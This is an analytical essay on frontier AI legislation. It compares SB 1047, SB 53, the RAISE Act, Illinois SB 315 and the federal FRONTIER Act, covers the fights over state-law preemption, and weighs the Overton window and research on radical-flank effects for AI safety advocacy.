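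China first regulated recommendation algorithms, then synthetic media, generative AI services and the labelling of AI content. Each set of rules could reuse parts of the last, such as the requirement to register algorithms with the government. Narrow rules can therefore add up to wide coverage. China's rules are poor evidence about winning majorities, though, because Chinese agencies do not need the votes of an elected opposition. The Stimson Center reported in 2025 that China was also working on a far-reaching AI law, probably in part to increase government control.

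South Korea's legislature merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it in December 2024. The law took effect on schedule in January 2026. It combines support for the AI industry with duties for "high-impact" systems and labeling requirements for AI-generated content. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The low fines and grace period probably help explain why the law took effect on time, since delaying enforcement is easier on everyone than delaying the law. However, they also make the duties close to voluntary for a large company.

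### The National AI Charter Act

Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, the Washington Democrat behind the proposed National AI Charter Act, argues against narrow bills. In *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), she says that treating privacy, children's safety, workers' rights and monopoly as separate issues has let lobbyists "divide the broad coalition of their victims" and stall single-issue bills one at a time.

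Her alternative borrows from the way the United States licenses banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) sets out the main conditions:

- A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both.
- High-risk systems would need testing in isolated government facilities and federal approval before release.
- Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.
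- Boards would include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.
- Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.
- A tax on certain uses of data would help pay for direct payments to Americans.

The list addresses complaints from nearly everyone who is unhappy with AI companies, which is how a broad law gathers support, but it also gives nearly every part of the industry a reason to oppose the proposal. Chartered companies could not take part in search or social media, or own businesses in retail, banking or pharmaceuticals. In *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026), Jayapal, whose district includes Amazon's headquarters, confirms that Amazon Web Services would have to choose between its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems.

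Her account of stalled single-issue bills fits the whistleblower bill, which had not reached a markup after 18 months, but not the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which addressed only one harm and passed. Her plan would also change tax, labour, competition and copyright law, so it would probably have to go through several House committees.

Legislators cannot yet vote on the plan because it is a framework without bill text. It does not define "AI company", so a bank that trains its own fraud detector might or might not need a charter. Many firms cannot know whether to fight the plan until Jayapal defines the term. This keeps potential opponents quiet for now, but it also leaves legislators with nothing definite to support.

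Jayapal uses a single victim's story to argue publicly for a very broad law. Her Capitol Forum article, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), opens with Sam, a 19-year-old who died after asking ChatGPT for advice about drugs. Such stories usually accompany narrow laws, and a reader moved by this one might be satisfied with a rule about chatbots and drugs.

### What breadth buys

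Supporters of broad laws say these laws cover harms nobody foresaw and leave fewer gaps between statutes. The AI Act's record is mixed. Its original bans did not clearly cover nudification apps, its tiers did not fit general-purpose models, and its definition of a serious incident did not fit a model that attacks another company. Legislators or officials had to extend the law each time.

After the scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, the EU could add a ban on tools that make such images to a law that already had definitions, regulators and penalties. Negotiators agreed on the text in May, and it was in force by the end of July. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act still does not cover these tools. A framework seems to help more by reducing the work needed to respond to new harms than by anticipating them.

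The Stimson Center argues against a single comprehensive AI law. It says AI is a collection of different methods and uses, and that a collapse in the job market has too little in common with a new bioweapon for one policy to deal with both. A comprehensive law would also need precise provisions in many areas at once, which are difficult to write while experts disagree about the technology. The center's last objection is that legislators who wait for a grand agreement may leave people unprotected. This objection applies to proposals that would suspend state laws until Congress acts, but not to Jayapal's framework, which would leave existing laws in place and let states go further.

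The complaint that broad laws burden harmless uses has good support, since the EU conceded the point when it narrowed its definition of a safety component. So does the complaint about uncertainty. A company that did not know which standard to follow in 2026 could redesign a harmless product unnecessarily, delay selling it, or risk being wrong. Amendments can fix both problems, but each one is another opportunity to lobby. The EU has already removed machinery from most of the AI Act, and by August 2027 the Commission has to decide which of the Act's requirements to limit for other products whose own safety laws offer equivalent protection. Makers of medical devices, toys and lifts will have a reason to argue that the safety laws for their products already do.

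## How frontier safety bills are bargained into law

Companies and governments did much of their bargaining over the EU's AI Act after it became law. In the United States, most bargaining over frontier AI has happened before a governor signs a bill, and it has spanned a series of related bills. Later bills borrowed from earlier ones, so comparing them shows which duties legislators dropped and which they later restored.

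The table compares SB 1047 as California's legislature passed it, three state laws in their final form, and the federal FRONTIER Act as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July 2026.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | FRONTIER Act (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million to train | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, in three tiers |
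| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow | Write, publish and follow | Write, publish and follow | The same, from 2028 | The same, with federal minimum requirements |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly, plus six-monthly assessments of the largest developers |
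| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut models down | None | None | None | Government can suspend a model |
| Liability for harm | State can sue over harm or imminent threats | None added | None added | None added | None added |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying a suspension |
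| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025 | Signed, July 2026 | In committee |

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have required developers to submit safety plans to California's attorney general and to keep the ability to turn off models they directly controlled. If such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have held the developer liable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

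California's Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. In August its sponsor, Scott Wiener, responded to advice from industry by removing a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalty for perjury (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved it again by 30 to 9. The concessions may have won some votes, but more senators voted against the amended bill than against the original.

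Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

After the veto, Wiener dropped the shutdown requirement and the liability for harm. SB 53 kept the safety plan but gave developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report most incidents. An earlier version of the bill required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement in September 2025, shortly before the final votes.

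### Testing the veto message

Governor Newsom's main stated objection was to which models SB 1047 covered. He wrote that people might draw a "false sense of security" from a bill aimed solely at the biggest and costliest models. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes his warning that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

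Both objections apply to SB 53, which he signed a year later, because it also covers only the largest models and takes no account of where a model is used. Neither bill would have covered a small model that was unusually good at designing pathogens. New York and Illinois then adopted similarly narrow coverage. In Congress, Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has presented narrow coverage as a strength, saying that the bill covers only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance.

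Newsom's reasoning is partly defensible. A law that promises to prevent catastrophes may reassure people more than one that makes companies publish their plans, so leaving out small models could mislead the public less under SB 53 than under SB 1047. But in that case the problem with SB 1047 was how much it promised, and extending it to small models would not have solved that problem.

The companies' opposition explains the difference between the two bills better than Newsom's stated reason does. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) notes near the start that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. SB 53 covers much the same developers as SB 1047 but lacks the duties that would have cost them most. This shows that Newsom was willing to sign a bill that did not fix the problem he had named, though it does not prove that his stated reason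 was insincere.

### New York's stronger bill and weaker law

In June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53, New York's legislature passed a more demanding bill. Its main duties, described in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025), applied to developers that spent at least $100 million on training. They had to publish a safety protocol and implement "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed over 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could sue for between $10 million and $30 million.

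Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to resemble SB 53. The amended law assigns the main duties based on a company's revenue instead of its training costs, so a company that spends $200 million on a model but earns only $50 million a year no longer has them. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent and dropped a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But New York kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

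Salib wrote in support of the earlier version. Critics had complained that its terms were vague, that there were too few auditors, and that the attorney general lacked enough resources. Salib replied that similar complaints would apply to almost any law, and that vague terms can be useful when nobody yet knows the best precautions. He thought people who feared catastrophic risks should accept the proposed law because Congress was unlikely to pass a better one soon.

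He was right about Congress, which had still not passed a frontier safety law 18 months later. But Hochul and the legislature largely met the critics' objections to vagueness by removing much of the language that would have required officials and courts to decide which risks were unreasonable.

### Why plans and incident reports survived

All five bills require a published safety plan and incident reports. One reason is that leading developers already wrote such plans voluntarily, so requiring them added little work. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that even SB 1047's safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. If so, SB 53 kept a good part of its predecessor.

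Officials can also enforce these duties without deciding whether a model is safe. An attorney general can check whether a company published a plan, followed it, and reported incidents on time. To enforce the original RAISE bill, the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that a developer's safeguards were not "appropriate", probably with expert witnesses on both sides.

Legislators might have dropped the duties that need an official judgement because they were difficult to enforce, or because companies fought hardest against them. It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered, because these duties also expose companies to the largest claims. Disclosure duties do not always pass either. Utah's HB 286 consisted largely of safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and it failed after the White House opposed it.

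The drawback of this approach is that each company largely decides what it has to do. Suppose one developer promises to test its models for ten dangers and another promises to test for two. If both test for five, only the first faces a penalty, because it broke its plan, even though the second did the same work.

### Audits return in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 brought back outside audits. It borrows much of its text from the California and New York laws but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from companies' own reports towards outside verification.

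Illinois SB 315 passed with its audit requirement by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026) by Airia, a company that sells AI governance software. The sponsors had made several changes to win that support. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who can act as an auditor, what an audit must include and how auditors must protect companies' secrets. Legislators also delayed the audit requirement from 2027 to 2028 and specified that private citizens cannot sue under the law.

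Illinois made the audit rules in SB 315 more detailed during the negotiations, and the extra detail reassured people who might otherwise have objected. A company can accept an audit more easily if it knows who will see its records and what they may copy. The bill's success is some evidence against the idea that legislators avoid technical duties.

The outside scrutiny that SB 315 restored is also limited. An Illinois audit checks whether a company complied with the law and its own safety plan, but it does not require the auditor to decide whether the plan was good enough.

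Auditing raises practical problems too. At a Washington conference on 1 December 2026, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, said legislators in his state were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, who runs the technology trade group CCIA, said lawmakers first had to define what an audit measures. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Schruers suggested borrowing from established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. That could make audits more consistent, but the EU's experience suggests the standards might arrive late.

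### What the FRONTIER Act adds

The federal bill has changed considerably since Obernolte and Trahan published their broader draft in June 2026.

| Provision | June draft | July bill | Trahan's November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Covers more incidents |
| Outside checks | Every six months for large developers | Yearly audits for large developers, six-monthly assessments for very large ones | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new models |
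| State laws | Three-year freeze on laws about how developers build models | No state duties in three areas, with no end date | Displaces only weaker state laws |

Large developers would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire a private assessor, licensed by the Commerce Department, to decide whether their precautions were adequate. Legislators had removed this kind of judgement from the state bills.

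Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A specialist would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a deadly cyberattack. This test is as open-ended as "reasonable care", but the specialist would apply it before a disaster, while a court would judge reasonable care afterwards.

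The assessor would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to say what it intended to do, and the assessor another seven to say whether that was enough. The July text leaves the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and does not require the developer to carry out every recommendation. Trahan's revision would let federal officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast.

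Assessors would have a reason to be strict, because they could lose their licence if a model they had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. But they would also have reasons to be lenient, because the developer would choose and pay them, and they could be sued over a catastrophe only if they had caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct. The bill tries to limit the risk of leniency by requiring the department to check that assessors are independent of the industry and Congress's audit office to report on them every year.

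SB 1047 would have required developers to build in the ability to shut down their models. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials would not have to wait for an incident, as they would under the AI Kill Switch Act. A provisional order could last 45 days, and a court could not normally review it until the secretary issued a final order. Final orders would last 90 days, and renewing one would require new findings.

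A suspension would normally extend to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by distilling a smaller copy. The bill would also bar the federal government from restricting a model on these grounds in any other way. This would make it harder for an administration to punish a company by using powers meant for other purposes.

A Republican and a Democrat have proposed federal duties that are in several respects stricter than those Newsom vetoed. In return, the July bill offered companies relief from state laws.

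### How companies influence the bills

Companies opposed SB 1047 openly but have since become more involved in writing legislation. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the bills that passed in New York and Illinois, and both took part in the Illinois negotiations. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws can create a national standard before Congress acts.

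When companies help write a bill, legislators get one that companies know how to follow and are less likely to fight. The companies also gain influence over what the bill leaves out. The public record seldom shows which sentences a company proposed, so it is hard to tell whether a duty that all the large developers accept is well designed or simply undemanding. SB 315's audits suggest that company involvement does not always lead to the weakest option.

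Funding election campaigns is another method. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, published in December 2025, Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, wrote that AI companies had put hundreds of millions of dollars into political action committees that year. Butler was arguing against the industry, and committees do not necessarily spend what they raise. One such committee, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with a candidate. Its main target for 2026 was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that it planned to spend many millions of dollars on advertisements against him.

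Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June 2026 by 69.5 percent to 30.5, Broadband Breakfast reports, even though the White House had opposed his bill. A state primary depends on many local matters, so this result shows only that a Republican can sponsor a frontier safety bill and still win. In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which made the industry's preferred kind of federal law harder to pass. Neither result measures the effect of campaign spending. Spending can also discourage other legislators from sponsoring a bill, which would not show up in vote counts.

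Trade groups have concentrated on getting one national rule. Lobbying for a single federal law is easier than lobbying against 50 state laws, and a federal law can remove duties that companies have already failed to block.

### The fight over preemption

Supporters of preemption first tried to stop states from regulating AI without passing a federal law to replace the state rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced the 99-to-1 vote of 1 July 2025 that removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. Republicans then tried to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill but dropped it in December.

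Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. An order cannot repeal a state law, as Butler pointed out, so its effect depended on the federal government winning lawsuits or on states wanting the money. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month.

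On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to preempt state laws imposing "undue burdens". *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the framework would have let states keep laws of general application, including those protecting children and consumers. The framework opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. Blackburn, who had led the attack on the moratorium, now proposed a bill that combined preemption with protections for children, creators and conservative speech. Her change suggests that some Republicans had objected less to preemption itself than to getting nothing in exchange for it.

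Colorado shows how pressure on states can work without a new federal statute. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's complaint that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably strengthened the Act's opponents, but legislators had been trying to rewrite it long before the executive order.

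The June draft of the Great American AI Act proposed a more balanced trade, which would have required audits while freezing state laws on developing AI models for three years. The audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Hendrix lists two software and technology trade groups among the draft's supporters. Its opponents included the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. On 16 June, 203 legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful overall.

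The FRONTIER Act narrowed preemption to three areas, barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own agencies. Rep. Lori Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targeted.

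The word "new" could let a state argue that it can keep enforcing duties that were in force before the federal law. The sponsors evidently meant to displace those duties, but a court would start with the text. The July bill covers fewer subjects than the June draft, but its preemption could last longer because it has no three-year limit.

On 19 November, after the midterms, Trahan published a summary that changed the clause to floor preemption. This would reassure people who feared losing SB 315's audits but remove much of what the industry hoped to gain.

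In early December 2026 the FRONTIER Act was still a House bill under revision. The House had sent it to the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte had not accepted Trahan's changes, and the bill had about a month before it would lapse. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but doubted that any law would be comprehensive.

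### Is there a patchwork?

Lawyers disagree about whether the three frontier laws conflict. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at Skadden (2026) say SB 315 adds to an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they have in effect created a national standard, because developers offer their models everywhere.

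The table of bills mostly supports the second view. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will normally meet California's slower deadline too, and one that hires an auditor for Illinois breaks no rule in New York. Following the strictest state on each point should satisfy all three, though the company still has to file separate reports and watch for differences in definitions. Salib predicted in 2025 that states would copy a well-drafted law because copying is easier than writing a new one. They did, but a future state could still write a different law.

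Schruers's best example of a real conflict comes from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect or keep to do so. He also warns that states may define AI products differently, and that small businesses may withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. These concerns are reasonable for state technology laws in general, but they do less to justify the FRONTIER Act's preemption, which preserves state rules on age verification and displaces laws that place their main duties on very large companies.

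CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

Most of the estimate therefore depends on state laws slowing adoption, preemption removing the delay, faster adoption making workers more productive, and the government collecting more tax as a result. If the effect on adoption were half as large and tax revenue fell in proportion, the total would drop to about $320 billion. If state laws did not slow adoption at all, only about $39 billion would remain. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. A law requiring a few developers to publish safety plans is unlikely to affect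 how quickly a hospital or a shop adopts AI, so the figure is a poor guide to the value of preempting SB 53.

Opponents of preemption argue that states can try different approaches and respond faster than Congress. Fiefia criticised the proposed freeze, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and have states handle matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. If it did, he thinks, ordinary legal principles could resolve any direct conflict between state and federal duties without a broad ban on state laws.

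Floor preemption comes close to Butler's position, but someone has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a state required audits twice a year and gave developers 15 days to report an incident, while federal law required yearly audits and reports within 72 hours. A court comparing the laws duty by duty would keep the state's audit rule and displace its deadline, but a court comparing them as a whole would have to decide whether more frequent audits make up for slower reports. Congress could avoid that dispute by requiring courts to compare each duty separately, though companies would still have to follow whichever state was strictest.

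## The Overton window and the dispute over how to use it

All five frontier safety bills, from SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act, assume that companies will keep building more powerful models. Some campaigners want governments to stop them. Supporters and opponents of such a ban often say it is outside the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme.

The Overton window began as a description of how politicians choose policies. Activists later turned it into a tactic of making an extreme demand so that a smaller one looks moderate. A person can accept the description and still think the tactic is foolish.

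### Overton's legal pad

Joseph Overton was an engineer who became a senior vice-president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s he wanted to explain what think tanks are for. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, his model was a legal pad numbered from 0 to 100 with a sliding plastic window that showed only 30 to 60. If the numbers were tax rates, a politician could safely propose any visible rate. Anyone who wanted a rate of 20 percent had to move the window first.

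Overton died in a plane crash in 2003, and his colleagues named the idea after him. Russell (2006), who wrote the center's earliest published account for general readers, uses Michigan's schools as an example. In the 1980s, politicians there could suggest small changes to home-schooling rules, but they could not seriously propose charter schools, which are publicly funded and independently run. As voters learned about the alternatives, charter schools became safe to support and restrictions on home schooling became risky. Russell concludes that a think tank should work on changing what the public accepts instead of pushing only for policies that are already possible.

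Lehman (2009), a colleague of Overton's who became president of the Mackinac Center, stresses that politicians seldom move the window themselves. Social movements change what people accept, and politicians then react. In his view, a politician who backs a policy outside the window either is a rare leader who can shift it alone or risks a very hard re-election campaign. In its current explanation of the window, the center calls politicians "more followers than they are leaders".

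### Finding the edges of the window

Researchers could test this claim about elections by checking whether politicians who support policies outside the window lose votes, but they would first have to know where the window is. In The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window*, Lehman admits that the window's upper and lower limits are "a judgment call", and that the model gives a slight appearance of precision to what might otherwise look like a guess.

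Russell writes that only proposals inside the window succeed. Without an independent measure of where the window lies, this argument can become circular. If the only evidence that a bill was outside the window is that it failed, calling it outside the window does not explain the failure. Bills also fail for other reasons. The Ratepayer Protection Act stalled in the Senate even though almost the whole House had voted for it.

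Lehman's exception for rare leaders makes the theory even harder to test. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* names two apparent counterexamples from the 2016 presidential campaign. A defender of the theory could reply that both men were rare leaders, or that public opinion had moved before anyone noticed. No result can count against the theory if every defeat is taken to show that a policy was outside the window and every victory that the window had moved.

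A better test would use evidence from before the vote. Researchers could ask legislators anonymously which policies they would sponsor, and which they would support if their voters never found out. They could then check whether sponsors of the riskier policies lost votes at the next election. One case already suggests that a bill can fail without being electorally dangerous for its sponsor. Doug Fiefia's frontier safety bill died in Utah after the White House opposed it, but he later won his primary easily.

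The window also depends on what politicians believe. In an earlier explanation quoted by The Christian Science Monitor, the center defined the window by what politicians "believe they can support and still win re-election". They can be wrong about this, so voters may accept a policy that most legislators consider too risky to support. Each legislator also answers to different voters, so a policy that one can safely propose may be too risky for the majority needed to pass it.

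Another difficulty is that Overton arranged policies on a single scale, from more government intervention to less. That works for tax rates, but it is hard to say whether a yearly audit of a frontier developer intervenes more or less than a local ban on data centres. On a single scale, people who accept two policies should also accept everything between them. In 2026 voters approved dozens of local restrictions on data centres, and a House committee approved voluntary AI programmes almost unanimously, while mandatory federal audits remained stalled. Different people made these decisions, so the results don't disprove the model, but they suggest that people care about more than the amount of intervention.

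### From description to tactic

In Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*, the columnist Matthew Yglesias calls the tactical version a "mutant" of Overton's idea. He compares it to cinemas offering an absurdly big "large" drink so that the medium seems reasonable. One guide for activists advised supporters of a public option (a government health insurance plan) to promote single-payer health care, in which the government insures everyone, so that the public option would look conservative.

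When Overton argued for an unpopular policy, he wanted to persuade people that it was good and eventually to enact it. In the tactical version, the extreme policy doesn't have to be good, and the person proposing it may not want it.

Yglesias accepts that comparisons can change what seems moderate. He thinks Bernie Sanders's campaign for single-payer health care in 2016 made Joe Biden's 2020 health plan look fairly modest. But he argues that Sanders's campaign was constructive because single-payer is a workable policy that other countries already have. By contrast, he says the slogan "abolish the police" made Democratic leaders avoid police reform altogether.

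He also distinguishes this tactic from ordinary bargaining, in which a sponsor starts with a strong bill and concedes parts of it. Bargaining works only with people who accept the bill's basic purpose, because someone who thinks the purpose is stupid won't negotiate. On this view, SB 53 could follow SB 1047 because enough people in California already thought that frontier AI needed some regulation.

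Yglesias's cases are suggestive, but he chose them to make a point, and much else changed while activists were using those slogans. Psychologists have repeatedly found that a high opening number raises people's later estimates, which gives the tactic some support. But a price is much simpler than a law, and a high price does not usually make shoppers distrust other sellers, whereas an extreme political demand might make people distrust more moderate advocates.

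### Experiments on radical flanks

Sociologists call the more extreme wing of a movement its radical flank. It might make the moderates look reasonable by contrast or discredit them by association. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people.

In the first experiment, participants read about two animal-rights groups. The researchers varied the first group's demands, which were either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. They separately varied its tactics. The group either held peaceful marches, or it blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The second experiment used climate groups in the same way.

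When the first group used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal-rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment, which used a different scale. Each increase is about 0.14 standard deviations, which is small compared with how much people's answers varied.

Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment, but they sharply reduced support for the group that made them. In the animal-rights experiment, support for that group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it demanded an end to eating animals.

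The result about demands is more relevant to AI, because campaigners for a pause make a radical demand but mostly pursue it legally, through lobbying, public education and peaceful protest. In these experiments, radical demands neither increased nor reduced support for the moderates. This is evidence against both the hope that calling for a ban will make audits more popular and the fear that it will make them less popular. But the participants were members of the public, and legislators may react differently. Simpson and colleagues also warn that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which probably made a favourable contrast more likely.

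A larger experiment found no benefit for a more moderate climate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. The researchers compared a control group with people who read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These losses were greater when the protest was more extreme.

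*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect depended on the setting. Participants read invented newspaper articles about movements that were entirely peaceful, entirely violent or mixed. In a British study of 485 people, about a campaign for sustainable food at a university, a violent wing increased support for the moderates. In an American study of 455 people, about a campaign against fracking, the moderates did not clearly gain support, but the violent group lost support because of the contrast with them. People who already sympathised with the American campaign reacted more strongly.

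Research on real protests is just as mixed. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, spent a week blocking the M25 motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. But the study did not randomly assign people to hear about the protest, so something else may have caused the change.

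Dasch and colleagues also cite studies of how people voted. One found that the Green Party did worse in places near environmental sabotage, and another linked violent protests against racism to more white votes for Republicans. These results deserve some extra weight because voting has consequences that answering a survey doesn't.

Protest can also make activists less popular without reducing support for their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme protests turned people against the activists but not against climate action. Both studies had much smaller samples than the French one, so they could have missed a small effect. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (2026) concludes that the group did not turn the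 public or policymakers against Britain's Net Zero policies, although its effect on support for the climate movement was less clear.

A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, found that radical groups can either strengthen or weaken moderates, and are more likely to weaken them when they use violence. Studies reporting no effect were rare, perhaps partly because journals are less likely to publish them.

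The studies give campaigners little reason to adopt extreme tactics to help their moderate allies. The allies gain little or nothing, and the tactics usually hurt the radical group. The studies provide much less evidence on whether an extreme but peaceful demand affects what legislators will consider.

### Small wins or plain speaking

Some people who work on AI safety policy think advocates rely too much on the image of a window, which suggests that a push will either move it or leave it where it is. They argue that pushing for a policy can also narrow the range of ideas policymakers will consider. Policymakers have little time, so they judge proposals by how credible the supporters seem and by whether experts agree. One proposal that sounds unreasonable can make them dismiss its supporters' allies as well. These critics believe, for example, that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky did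 such damage by publicly discussing attacks on data centres.

These critics prefer small wins. A lobbyist might first get a reporting duty passed, which is useful in itself and makes the next step smaller. They say the more effective groups in Washington usually work this way, but acknowledge that they know of little systematic evidence for this.

Research on legislators supports part of the argument. Fong found that members of Congress take cues from colleagues they trust, and Zelizer found no measurable effect when an outside advocate briefed legislators. These findings suggest that credibility matters a great deal. But neither study tested whether one group's radical demand damages another group's credibility, which is the claim that would justify asking radicals to keep quiet.

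Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urges advocates to state the danger plainly. His organisation expects superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. He thinks officials take the warning more seriously from someone who does not sound embarrassed by it.

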